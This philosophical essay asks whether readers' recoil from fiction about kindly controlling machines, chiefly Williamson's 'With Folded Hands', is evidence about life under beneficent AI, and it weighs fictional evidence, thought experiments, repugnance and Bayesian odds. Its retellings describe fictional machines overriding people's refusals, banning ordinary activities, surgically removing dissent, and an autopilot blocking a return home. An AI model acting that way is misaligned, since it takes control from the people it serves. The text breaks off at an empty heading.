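# Whether dystopian intuitions from fiction are trustworthy evidence about beneficent AI

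## Stories about kind machines and the reaction they provoke

Science fiction contains many machines that look after people. They cook, clean, do the jobs and keep everyone out of danger, and most readers recoil from the worlds that result, even when nobody in them is hungry, ill or afraid. This raises the question of whether the reaction is evidence of anything outside the stories, and above all whether it is evidence that life under a capable and well-meaning artificial intelligence would be bad. The question is partly about evidence and partly about ethics. The clearest case is "With Folded Hands", a novelette that the American writer Jack Williamson wrote just after the Second World War.

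### "With Folded Hands"

The story, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* (July 1947), begins with Underhill, who is struggling to sell household androids in a small town called Two Rivers. His androids are clumsy and will clear away dinner before anyone has eaten it. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a shop that was not there the week before. It offers "humanoids", small, black, graceful machines that turn out to be controlled by a single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV. Their slogan, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They charge no money, but people must sign over their property in exchange for the service.

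The next morning a humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office. He tells it that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It replies very politely that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. Men no longer need to care for themselves, it says, because the humanoids exist to keep them safe and happy. Driving home that day, he runs a stop light, and the police officer who comes over is also a humanoid. It has no interest in punishing him. It explains that driving is much too dangerous for humans, that humanoids will soon drive every car, and that the town will need no police once everyone is "completely supervised".

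Other people in Two Rivers are pleased, at least at first. One of Underhill's salesmen quits by telephone because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants a refund for an android that does everything the guarantee promised, because she has now seen a humanoid.

The restrictions then reach the home. The blog Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) reports that people may not open their own doors or shave themselves, and may play only with things made of a soft grey plastic. The humanoids also forbid arts, crafts, physical hobbies and suicide. If people keep objecting, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel and, as Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* adds, the memory of having rebelled. A radio adaptation kept this part of the plot, and Tangent Online's *Dimension X* describes its resisters as lobotomized into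 passive acceptance.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, proves to be the humanoids' inventor. His discovery in physics had set off the war that ruined his home planet, and in remorse he built the machines so that people could never do such a thing again. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain from a distance, but the humanoids have known about the plan all along. They operate on Sledge, who comes back with no memory of having created them and says he is happy. According to Schlock Value, Underhill decides that his best chance of survival is to fake being happy too. A humanoid drives him home, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for them to do. Williamson prepares for this image on the first evening, when Underhill, who likes working with his hands, whistles while mending a sagging screen door.

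The humanoids follow a one-sentence directive to serve, obey and protect people, with no rule for which duty gives way when they conflict. They put protection first. Almost anything a person does carries some risk of injury, and the humanoids are numerous and attentive enough to remove the risk by removing the activity, so they ban razors, for example. People who lose enough of their activities become miserable, which the humanoids treat as another harm and cure with surgery.

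Williamson's directive was not especially careless by the standards of its time. Troynovant compares it to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and must protect itself where the other two permit. Asimov explicitly ranks protection above obedience, so a literal-minded robot under his laws would have about as much justification for confiscating the razor as Williamson's robots do. William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the novelette as a comment on Asimov's vision. Asimov had stated the laws in 1942, and by 1947 *Astounding*'s readers knew the benevolent robot well. Williamson looked at it from another angle rather than returning to the murderous kind.

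Readers have mostly found the result horrible. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *The Humanoids*, the novel that grew out of the novelette, calls the novelette's conclusion chilling and dystopian. The Libertarian Futurist Society, for which Stoddard was writing, gave the story its 2018 Hall of Fame award as a notable pro-freedom work. The blogger at Schlock Value is fine with an end to jobs and to worries about food and shelter, but objects when the machines forbid harmless pastimes and start cutting into brains. The blogger also finds the story implausible, because a really intelligent and benevolent caretaker would notice that boredom and confinement are bad for people.

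That half-hearted recoil is more informative than the wholehearted kind. In Williamson's story, the machines take away people's work, then their risky pleasures, then their safe ones, then their power to refuse, and finally, in Sledge's case, a man's own past. A reader who recoils from all of these losses together has not yet identified which of them caused the reaction.

### Keepers, captives and comfort

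A **beneficent AI** is an AI system that aims at the good of the people it affects and is able to bring it about. The humanoids are certainly able, but whether they aim at people's good is open to dispute. The Schlock Value complaint is, in effect, that they don't. They aim at safety and contentment, and if there is more to a person's good than that, they have the wrong aim. Someone who recoils for this reason is objecting to a bad imitation of beneficent AI, not to beneficent AI as such.

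**Pampered captivity** is a safe and comfortable life run by a keeper whom the person cannot overrule or leave. The humanoids offer this life to the people of Two Rivers, who have nowhere else to go because the machines are spreading to every inhabited planet. A beneficent AI could instead let people overrule it or leave. Whether it would depends on whether control over one's own life is part of one's good.

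A **dystopian intuition** is the immediate judgment, made on reading or watching a story, that the life it shows is bad although its inhabitants are comfortable. Underhill's life at the end of the story falls outside this definition because he is frightened and lying to keep himself off the operating table, so his life has obviously gone badly. Sledge is a harder case. He has lost the guilt he carried for decades, and he appears to mean it when he says he is happy. If his life after the operation is a bad one, it is bad in some way that he cannot feel.

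In some other famous stories of this kind, people are ordinarily kept as Sledge is, though not always by machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room, while a vast Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the touch of a button. They come to revere it. When one young man climbs to the surface without permission, its repair apparatus drags him back, and when the Machine finally breaks down, the people die. Forster's Machine confines people but has no evident wishes for them, good or bad. An Aberystwyth University page on fears of technology treats Williamson's story as a variation on the same theme of technological disaster. A large difference is that Williamson's humanoids, unlike Forster's Machine, work perfectly from beginning to end.

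Human Controllers, not machines, run the World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). The state breeds its citizens in bottles, conditions them from infancy to want the lives it has assigned them, and gives them a pleasure drug, soma, for any discontent that remains. The Controllers defend this system rather well. John, an outsider, argues with one of them and claims the right to be unhappy. Like Williamson's story, the novel depicts a contented, managed population, but whatever readers object to in it cannot be rule by machines.

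Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) has a machine keeper of a sort. Humanity has spent seven centuries on a luxury starship, where robots serve passengers who ride in hover chairs and are too heavy to walk. The ship's autopilot prevents a return to Earth because of an old secret order from the corporation that built the ship, and the captain has to get to his feet and switch it off. The passengers can therefore overrule their keeper, with effort. The autopilot is also following a dead executive's instructions rather than forming its own view of what would be good for the passengers.

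The main favourable portrayal comes from Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a very wealthy civilization in which artificial Minds, far cleverer than any human, run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. There is no money and very little law. People study, play, throw parties, change their bodies, and live for centuries. Many readers say they would move there, though Banks sets most of his plots at its edges. In practice no human could outvote the Minds, but anyone who dislikes the arrangement may leave, and some characters do. By the definition above, the Culture has keepers but no captives. The contrast with Two Rivers suggests that machine rule alone does not set off the dystopian intuition in everyone, and that the locked door or the forbidden hobby may contribute a good deal to it. But the two stories differ in too many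 other ways for the comparison to settle this.

### Three conclusions a reader might draw

A reader disturbed by "With Folded Hands" might come away believing any of three things. The first is a forecast that powerful AI, told to protect people, will behave like the humanoids. The second is a value judgment that a life like the one in Two Rivers would be bad. The third is a psychological claim that people would reject such a life if they were offered it or found themselves living it.

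Forecasts and value judgments are easily confused in these stories. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said the theme in his notes was that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. That sounds like a forecast, but the humanoids destroy no cities and kill nobody in Two Rivers. Anyone who calls them destructive must already have judged that what they take away was worth having.

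One of the three claims can also be true when another is false. Perhaps no engineer will ever write so crude a directive, but that would not make life under it any better. Perhaps machines will take over every risky task and people will be better off. The stories mostly show people accepting the arrangement. Two Rivers welcomes the humanoids when they first arrive, and Huxley's citizens would be horrified at the thought of living any other way. The claim that people would reject such a life may hold for readers hearing about it from outside but not for people who grew up in it. Rejection would not prove the life bad, since people sometimes turn down what would be good for them, and acceptance after surgery or conditioning proves very little about whether the life is good.

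The value judgment is the main question here because it is the claim closest to what readers feel, which is "this is bad" rather than "this is coming", and the hardest to check by other means. We can test a forecast about AI against how engineers build AI systems and how those systems behave, and we can test a claim about what people would choose by offering them choices. No comparable test exists for whether a comfortable, supervised life is a bad one. Philosophers rely heavily on judgments about imagined cases when they argue about such questions, so it matters a lot whether judgments of this kind deserve any trust.

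Whether and why the life would be bad depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers' answers fall into three families. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A hedonist has to say that the surgery did Sledge good if he is as happy as he claims to be. An objective-list theorist can say that it left him worse off, because he no longer knows who he is or what he made. A desire theorist has to decide whether to count the desires he had before the surgery or the ones he had afterward.

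Four doubts need to be addressed before anyone uses the recoil to settle that disagreement. First, Williamson made up the humanoids and everything that follows from them, so his fiction is not data. Second, stories need conflict, and a contented world gives a writer little to work with. Third, people favour what they are used to, and readers are used to doing things for themselves, such as opening doors. Fourth, the writers had their own purposes, which may have shaped the worlds they portrayed.

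If these doubts don't fully discredit the reaction, readers are probably responding to something about the life in the story. They may be noticing a loss of well-being, because being cared for without having any control is bad for people even when they feel fine. They may be noticing a loss of freedom, which wrongs the people being kept however kind their keeper is. Or they may be noticing that a life with nothing left to do has lost much of its meaning.

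## When a reaction to a story counts as evidence

The simplest of the four doubts is that Williamson made everything up. No town called Two Rivers ever handed its property over to machines, so nothing in the story can confirm or refute a claim about machines. **Generalizing from fictional evidence** means drawing conclusions about the real world from events that an author invented and selected for a story. LessWrong, a community website about reasoning, credits the term to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality. He set out the argument at length in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote it partly out of irritation that, more than half the time he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, they began by asking whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

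### Why a story is a poor forecast

A novelist can't spread probability over several possibilities the way an uncertain forecaster can. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability and a mysterious black discus with 45%. A whole book like this would be unreadable, so the author has to pick one weapon, one hero and one line of events, however uncertain they all are. Readers could try to correct for a known slant, such as film-makers' fondness for disasters that heroes survive, but the corrected story would still be a single line of events.

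Every detail a story adds makes the whole less probable, because a combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful machines arrive, that one central brain controls them, that it follows a one-sentence directive, that it puts protection above obedience, and that it operates on people who object. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, all five together have a chance of about 3%, though they feel more likely than that. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the early 1980s that forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in American-Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to such a break on its own. The extra event made the outcome easier to picture. A title like "the humanoids" has a similar effect because it makes dozens of ideas sound like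 one.

Yudkowsky also describes the problem in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Picking one scenario out of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits. Nearly all the work of forecasting is narrowing the possibilities to a few, but someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is acting as if they already had 98 of those bits and only about four scenarios were left.

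Yudkowsky thinks people treat remembered films as historical cases. They say "but didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they would use about a war on another planet much like Earth. Few people believe the films are prophecies, and Yudkowsky notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He caught himself treating fiction as history too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, and only then remembered that the character wasn't real.

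People who start from a story also adopt its questions. *The Matrix* leads people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than how many different kinds of artificial mind people might build or how far the outcome depends on choices made at the start. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as though those were the only options. "With Folded Hands" offers a similar choice, between clumsy androids that clear away dinner too early and perfect ones that lock the door. A reader can end up debating whether to accept total care without considering care that stops when asked.

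All of this counts against the forecast that powerful AI will behave like the humanoids. It counts much less against the judgment that life in Two Rivers would be bad, because how likely a life is and how good it would be are separate questions. The philosopher Gregory Currie made a similar distinction in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* (1995). He argued that people decide what is worth having partly by imagining themselves with it, and that fiction can help them imagine more than they could unaided. But no sensible person forms factual beliefs by noticing which events in a novel seem most desirable.

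To get from "life in Two Rivers is bad" to "life under a beneficent AI would be bad", however, a reader has to assume that life under a beneficent AI would resemble life in Two Rivers in whatever respects make it bad. That assumption is a forecast, and Yudkowsky's argument fully applies to it. In 2001, when President George W. Bush was deciding what to do about embryonic stem-cell research, an adviser read him passages from *Brave New World*, and Bush said they were on the edge of a cliff. He may have been right about the World State, but the novel was no evidence about whether stem-cell research would lead to Huxley's hatcheries.

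### Fiction as moral argument

In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), written two years after the essay on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky argues that fiction can be a valid form of moral argument as well as a persuasive one. He was replying to a reader who complained of coming round to his views while reading his new story, *Three Worlds Collide*, and took this as a sign of manipulation. In the story, humans meet powerful aliens called the Superhappies, who want to alter humanity so that nobody suffers.

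Yudkowsky's example is *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel of 1852. People judge slavery partly through their capacity to be hurt by someone else's pain. A slaveholder who meets only abstract propositions may never use that capacity, and will see himself as just making a good profit on something he owns. Stowe makes him imagine being a husband separated from his wife, or a man whipped for refusing to whip a fellow slave. If he then recoils, he has applied standards he already had to a case he had avoided looking at. Yudkowsky adds that abstract argument is, if anything, easier to abuse than fiction. Anyone can write the sentence "slavery is good for the slave", but it is harder to write a believable story in which that is true, because readers notice when the characters stop behaving like people.

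The economist Robin Hanson, whose objections Yudkowsky quotes in the post, was not persuaded. He argued that people hold inconsistent moral beliefs and don't like to admit it, so a good writer can move them by choosing which dilemmas they meet and in what order. Yudkowsky presumably chose his dilemmas to lead readers toward his own beliefs. Other authors do the same for their beliefs, and Hanson saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's to be better. He preferred academic philosophy, where the format makes hidden persuasion harder. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the explicit arguments first and had made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. Hanson replied that explicit arguments elsewhere give readers no reason to be less wary of a story.

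Some of the comments under the post support Hanson. One reader thought the Superhappies' argument got a fair hearing but their ending did not. To this reader, the ending in which humanity escapes them ran to two parts full of inventive turns, while the ending in which they prevail was a short, dull overview in which everybody considered the future horrible. Another reader could find no argument in the story for why escaping the alteration was worth the deaths of 15 billion people. So even an author who tried to be fair to his kindly aliens seemed to some readers to have tilted the result. The same caution applies to Williamson, who had no obligation to be fair to the humanoids.

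The two posts are mostly consistent. Near its end, the later one repeats the earlier one's warning that a story has to be specific, so it can't be a rational projection, and that telling people about the fallacy doesn't stop them committing it. Yudkowsky also grants that if enslaved people had had no experiences, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would have deceived everyone it moved. The novel's moral force therefore depended on facts that the novel couldn't establish. Mikkonen (2009), in *Assertions in Literary Fiction*, classes it as a thesis novel, in which a claim about the world governs the plot, and accepts the common objection that fiction does not by itself warrant the beliefs it conveys. Stowe's readers could get the warrant elsewhere, because former slaves had published their own accounts and Stowe brought out a volume of supporting documents the following year. Readers of "With Folded Hands"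 have no such testimony to consult, because Two Rivers and its residents are fictional.

The posts are still in some tension. The 2007 complaint that films fix the questions is very close to Hanson's complaint that novelists choose the dilemmas, and it is hard to see why this should matter for facts but not for values. The 2009 defence also relies on Yudkowsky's own view of ethics, in which human sympathy is part of what gives the word "should" its meaning. Someone who thinks moral truths are independent of human feelings needs a further reason to believe that the feelings track them. One commenter raised a historical version of this worry, that nearly everybody accepted slavery for thousands of years even though those people could presumably sympathize too. Another replied that sympathy didn't prevent slavery but that without it nobody would have stopped. If that's right, people who are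 capable of sympathy can fail to feel it about something terrible for a very long time.

### Stories as thought experiments

Philosophers who want to learn from stories often compare them with thought experiments, short invented cases that people use to test a claim by imagining what would follow. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. If imagining this case can teach us something about killing, a story about an invented town might also teach us something about care.

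Catherine Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, calls literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". Her account depends on exemplification, the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of. A fabric swatch exemplifies a pattern, and a laboratory experiment exemplifies a natural regularity by removing everything else that might affect the result. In later work she argued that a novelist also selects and isolates, arranging circumstances so that some feature of ordinary life stands out. On this view, Williamson's story is a sample of total protection. Every household has some protection, but it is usually so mixed with other things that nobody sees the pattern.

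The comparison of fiction to thought experiments has drawn heavy criticism. Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, argue that it fails because experiments are useful for leaving out the emotional language, symbols and subplots that novelists put in. They cite in support the philosopher David Egan, who accepts that people can build thought experiments out of fiction but denies that works of fiction are thought experiments. Each concrete element in a thought experiment stands for something in an argument, while much of a novel's meaning comes from how its concrete elements relate to one another, so reducing a novel to an argument loses most of what made it a novel.

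People's reactions to even simple thought experiments are unreliable. Borstner and Todorović collect studies in which people's verdicts on sacrificing one person for others shifted with the victim's ethnicity or nationality, or with whether the killer pushed someone or pulled a lever. Philosophers familiar with the dilemmas also answered differently depending on the wording. Borstner and Todorović reason that if reactions to a three-sentence trolley case are this sensitive to such details, reactions to a novelette with a sympathetic hero must be much more so.

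Borstner and Todorović illustrate this with two works by Ursula K. Le Guin. "The Matter of Seggri" is set on a planet with sixteen women for every man, where the men live in castles, play games, and have the privileges but none of the power. The women keep them out of education, supposedly for their own good. This is close to pampered captivity, but with human keepers. Readers easily see that the women's excuses are absurd and that men on Earth have used the same ones. In the satire "A Modest Proposal: Vegempathy", Le Guin describes harvesting and cooking vegetables as torment and slaughter, to suggest that vegetarians are no better than anyone else. Borstner and Todorović point out that even if plants could suffer, raising animals on them would kill many more plants than eating them directly. They think Le Guin reaches a correct conclusion in the first work and a wrong one in the second,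 both times by using emotional detail that doesn't support the argument.

As a remedy, they consider extracting the thought experiment and discarding the rest of the story. For Williamson's story, we might imagine machines that supply everything people need, prevent every activity that carries a risk of injury, and let nobody refuse or leave. We would also suppose that the people are content, then ask whether theirs is a good life. This version omits Underhill's fear, Sledge's guilt, the sinister black machines and the folded hands. A reader who still answers no has at least shown that those details weren't producing the answer.

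Borstner and Todorović are not very hopeful about extracting a case from a story either. Whoever extracts it must already know which details matter morally, which is what the case was supposed to reveal. If they keep too few details, any addition might reverse the verdict, and if they keep too many, the reader only confirms what the author wanted. This objection seems to me stronger against relying on one extracted case than against comparing several. A reader who doesn't know whether the locked door matters can imagine the same story with the door unlocked and see whether the recoil weakens.

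Currie has grown more sceptical. In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* he wrote that imagination provides low-grade information, but at very little risk. Trying out ways of life for real would be more reliable but would do a great deal of damage. By 2020, in *Imagining and Knowing*, he wanted evidence that readers learn anything at all. According to Peter Lamarque's review of the book, Currie concludes that literary works are too complex, and too dependent on style, to gain much from the comparison with thought experiments. Another of Currie's points in the book is more relevant to stories about kind machines. Novelists let readers be certain of what characters feel, though nobody has that certainty about real people, and there is no evidence about how an experience imagined while reading relates to the experience of someone actually in the situation. A reader who imagines being looked after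 by humanoids may be imagining only the first, horrified week. Williamson can stipulate that Sledge is happy, but he can't ensure that readers imagine that happiness accurately.

Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) are somewhat gentler in *Learning from Fiction*. They describe how a story can supply a reason to believe something even though its events never happened. In the film *Fail Safe* (1964), an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union gets past the safeguards. If the film had portrayed the safeguards accurately, it would have given viewers grounds to think nuclear war more likely. It apparently didn't portray them accurately, but people could find that out because the film showed a specific mechanism to compare with the real one. They think fiction is arguably an unreliable place to learn about values, since readers can't easily separate their response to the issue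 from their response to plot twists and likable characters. They add, fairly, that ordinary moral persuasion is full of rhetoric too, and that readers can at least put a novel down and think.

In *Learning from Fiction?*, the literary scholar Brian Boyd objects that Currie holds fiction to a standard of reliability that science doesn't meet, since scientists make bold guesses and often overturn them. This is a good defence of fiction as a source of ideas, but it doesn't support treating a reaction to fiction as a finding, because scientists test their guesses before relying on them.

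### Repugnance as a kind of knowledge

Some people would say that it is a mistake to look for an argument inside the story, because our revulsion can carry authority without one. The best-known defence of this view is an essay against human cloning by Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, which appeared in *The New Republic* in 1997 and in a law review as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). In the passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib (2009), Kass calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include incest between father and daughter even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder. He asks whether anyone can fully justify the horror we feel at these things, and whether failing to do so would make the horror suspect.

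Kass had fiction in mind as well as cloning. He submitted a later essay, *Preventing a Brave New World*, to Congress in support of a ban, and in introducing it he warned of a "post-human" future. His idea fits the dystopian intuition rather well. Many readers are sure that something is wrong with the World State but can't say what, since everybody in it is happy.

The standard reply is that people have felt just as certain that something was wrong when it wasn't. Many white Americans once found marriage between black and white people revolting and would have had just as much trouble saying why, but their revulsion expressed prejudice. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of such marriages in 1958 and 94% in 2021. Kass himself concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he thinks this isn't always an improvement.

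I don't think the reply shows that repugnance is worthless, or that Kass's list shows it is wise. Kass chose cases in which nearly everyone already agrees that the act is wrong, and in two of them, rape and murder, the harm to the victim is already an excellent argument against the act. His critics chose a case in which nearly everyone now agrees that the act is fine. Each side has shown only that people can feel repugnance in one kind of case. To judge repugnance as evidence, we need to know how much more often people feel it when something is wrong than when nothing is.

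### The reaction in odds form

Probability theory has a standard way to express this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of a reaction if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a certain comfortable, supervised life is bad for the people living it, and the reaction is a reader's recoil. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

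Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether the life in a story is bad, and would recoil with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a recoil changes the odds to 1.5 to 1 and raises the probability that the life is bad from 50% to 60%. The increase is small because the reader also recoils from most lives that are not bad. Out of 200 lives, half of them bad, the reader would recoil from 90 of the bad ones and 60 of the others, so 90 of the 150 recoils would be correct. If the reader recoiled from only 20 of the others, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would rise to about 82%.

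| Evidence, starting from 50% | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the life is bad |
|---|---|---|
| One recoil, 0.9 against 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| One recoil, 0.9 against 0.2 | 4.5 | about 82% |
| One recoil, 0.9 against 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Recoils from five independent stories, each at 1.5 | about 7.6 | about 88% |
| Recoils from five copies of one story | 1.5 | 60% |

The chance of recoiling from a bad life is 0.9 in every row for a single story, yet the results range from no change to 82%. We can therefore learn little about the strength of the evidence from how confident a reader is or how strongly they recoil. It depends almost entirely on how the same reader would respond to a life that was strange, comfortable and actually fine.

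Reactions to several stories can be much stronger evidence than a reaction to one, because independent ratios multiply. Five ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 7.6. The ratios are independent if, given whether the life is bad, the reaction to one story doesn't help predict the reaction to another. Five reprints of "With Folded Hands" fail this condition, because anyone who recoils from one will recoil from all of them. Stories by five authors who had read one another would be partly independent, and how independently Williamson, Forster, Huxley and the rest worked is a question about literary history.

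A reader who does *not* recoil also provides evidence. With the first pair of numbers, the chance of staying calm is 0.1 if the life is bad and 0.4 if it isn't. That ratio of 0.25 would lower the probability that the life is bad from 50% to 20%. When people recoil from almost everything, their calm is stronger evidence than their recoil. If readers who dread machine rule in Two Rivers would happily move to the Culture, their calm about the Culture may be stronger evidence than their horror at Two Rivers, though only about a life like the Culture's.

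The reader's prior belief also matters. A convinced hedonist might start by giving a contented life only a 10% chance of being bad. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise that to 33%, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to about 14%. Two reasonable people can therefore have the same reaction to a story, do the arithmetic correctly, and still reach very different conclusions.

The formula also shows why Yudkowsky's argument is so damaging to forecasts. Williamson, writing in 1947, would have been about equally likely to invent the humanoids whether or not real AI will one day behave like them, so the ratio for the existence of his story is close to 1. The prior odds of anything so detailed are tiny, and multiplying them by 1 leaves them tiny. For the value judgment, the evidence is the reader's response to the life described, which could at least in principle depend on whether that life is bad.

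The denominator still poses a philosophical problem. If a life is bad, any life exactly like it is presumably bad too, so it is odd to ask how readers would have reacted if that same life weren't bad. It makes more sense to consider a range of strange but comfortable lives, and compare how often people recoil from the bad ones with how often they recoil from the others. Someone still has to sort the lives into those two groups without relying on the recoil. The obvious place to start is with lives that real people have lived and reported on.

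### What a debunking explanation does

A **debunking explanation** explains why people hold a judgment, and would explain it equally well if the judgment were false. For example, the history of racial hierarchy in the United States explains the revulsion at interracial marriage. White Americans who grew up with segregation would have felt that revulsion whether or not the marriages harmed anyone.

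In the odds formula, a complete debunking explanation makes the two probabilities equal. If readers would recoil with probability 0.9 from any life run by machines, good or bad, the ratio is 1 and their recoil doesn't change the odds. The debunking explanation doesn't show that the life is good, and it doesn't affect any other grounds for thinking it bad.

Explaining a reaction doesn't debunk it. People pull their hands away from fire because ancestors who did so survived. This explains the reflex completely, but only because fire injures people. Similarly, readers may dislike the humanoids because they are used to running their own lives, but that doesn't explain why people got used to it. They may never have known anything else, or they may have kept the habit because it was good for them. If it was good for them, their dislike is some evidence that losing control of their lives would be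 bad.

Most debunking explanations also account for only part of a reaction. Suppose habit alone makes 60% of readers recoil from any unfamiliar life, good or bad. Suppose also that when the life really is bad, three quarters of the other 40% notice and recoil too. Then 60% of readers recoil from a harmless life and 90% from a bad one, which gives the earlier ratio of 1.5. In this model, a critic who proves that habit causes most of the recoil is correct, but the recoil is still evidence, though weak, that the life is bad.

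Partial explanations can still add up. If habit made only 30% of readers recoil, and the rest of the model stayed the same, the ratio would be 2.75 and one recoil would take an undecided reader to about 73%. If two more independent influences of the same strength were added, such as the way stories depend on trouble and the skill of an author with a point to make, the three together would make about 66% of readers recoil from a harmless life. The ratio would then drop to about 1.4, and the same recoil would take the reader only to 58%.

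## What the need for conflict does to these stories

Jack Williamson, who had been publishing fiction for more than fifty years when McCaffery interviewed him, said that fiction nearly always needs some kind of conflict to keep the plot moving. In his view, most conflict in mature fiction is between individuals and their society. If he is right, a writer who invents a kind and competent society still needs a source of conflict, and the easiest way to create one is to make the society go wrong or have somebody fight it.

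This suggests an argument against learning much from the failed paradises of fiction:

1. Stories need conflict.
2. A benevolent order that works supplies little of it.
3. So benevolent orders reach print mainly when they fail or when somebody resists them.
4. So the number of failed paradises in fiction is poor evidence of how often real ones would fail.

The conclusion holds up fairly well, though none of the steps leading to it is quite true as stated.

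### Do stories need conflict?

Writing manuals stress that stories need conflict. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card, who held that stories are about people's pain, and Jack Bickham, who taught that every scene must end in disaster. As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters. He thinks successful authors often slip back into this habit late in their careers, and he finds it almost physically painful to read.

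Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, tested a related idea on a large scale. Theorists of drama since Aristotle have put reversals, where things turn from good to bad or from bad to good, at the centre of plot. To find them, the researchers scored the words of each text from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). "Disaster" scores −3.1, for example, and "happy" +2.7. They averaged the scores over overlapping stretches of text, each five minutes long for films, to plot a line through the story. An algorithm then marked where the line's trend changed direction. In the romantic comedy *10 Things I Hate About You*, the line turns downward when a boy who has fallen for one sister runs into the rule that she can't date until her older sister does. The average film had about 14 reversals.

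| Kind of story | Number | Measure of success | Difference between the fewest reversals and the most | Variation in success explained by number and size of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | IMDb rating | about 1.4 stars | 2.1% |
| Television episodes | 19,339 | IMDb rating | about 0.35 stars | 0.3% |
| Novels | 8,663 | Downloads from Project Gutenberg | about 110% more downloads | 1.8% |
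| Fundraising pitches | 1,133 | Reaching the goal | about 39 percentage points | about 1%, on a looser measure |

Stories with more and larger reversals did better in all four groups. The 1.4-star difference for films is large because it compares the two extremes. A film with about three more reversals than average was rated about 0.17 stars higher, or 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for budget, length, genre, year and several other factors. They point out that a study of this kind can't establish cause, and that theirs included only films that had been released. If studios reject scripts in which nothing goes wrong, most of the effect would be on scripts that never became films, where this study couldn't detect it.

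A reversal also doesn't require a conflict, let alone a failing society. A courtship or a football season can turn from good to bad a dozen times while the society around it runs well. The study's result about tone is more relevant here. Other things equal, a typical increase in a film's positive language was associated with a rating about 0.19 stars lower. That drop was roughly twice the gain associated with a typical increase in the number of reversals. Television episodes and novels showed the same pattern, but the fundraising pitches, which concern real people, did not. Audiences for fiction therefore seem to mildly prefer darker stories. This gives a writer some reason to darken a kind world, but it doesn't show that every story needs conflict.

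### Can a working paradise supply a plot?

Yudkowsky suggests that readers of a story where everything goes right may miss striving rather than pain. *But you can't have a story where everyone is happy*, a later post in favour of more hopeful science fiction, offers some examples. In *The Martian*, an astronaut stranded on Mars has to keep himself alive, and the novel works without a villain or a rotten society back on Earth. Stories of exploration can work the same way.

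A story set in a benevolent order can therefore have plenty of plot, as long as people still have difficult things to do. The humanoids would forbid spaceflight and mountain climbing, so once they run Two Rivers, a character can attempt almost nothing except getting rid of them. The second premise is roughly true of pampered captivity, but false of many societies that would be good to live in.

A shortage of plots set in an imagined future may be a warning about that future. Yudkowsky once thought of advanced AI as a safe genie that would grant individual people's wishes. He accepted that this would end all stories, and he excused science fiction writers from trying to depict it. Much later, after rejecting the genie for other reasons, he thought the missing stories could have been a useful warning. His inability to think of a story he would want to read about that world might have pointed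 to the reason he wouldn't want to live in it.

Capable machines are also hard to write about. John Cramer, a physicist who also wrote science fiction, observed in 1990 that technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense, and that writers can't make their characters much cleverer than they are themselves. Anyone writing about a mechanical caretaker is therefore likely to give it a blind spot. Williamson may have needed the humanoids to be obtuse about boredom and confinement to have a story at all.

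### Where Banks puts his plots

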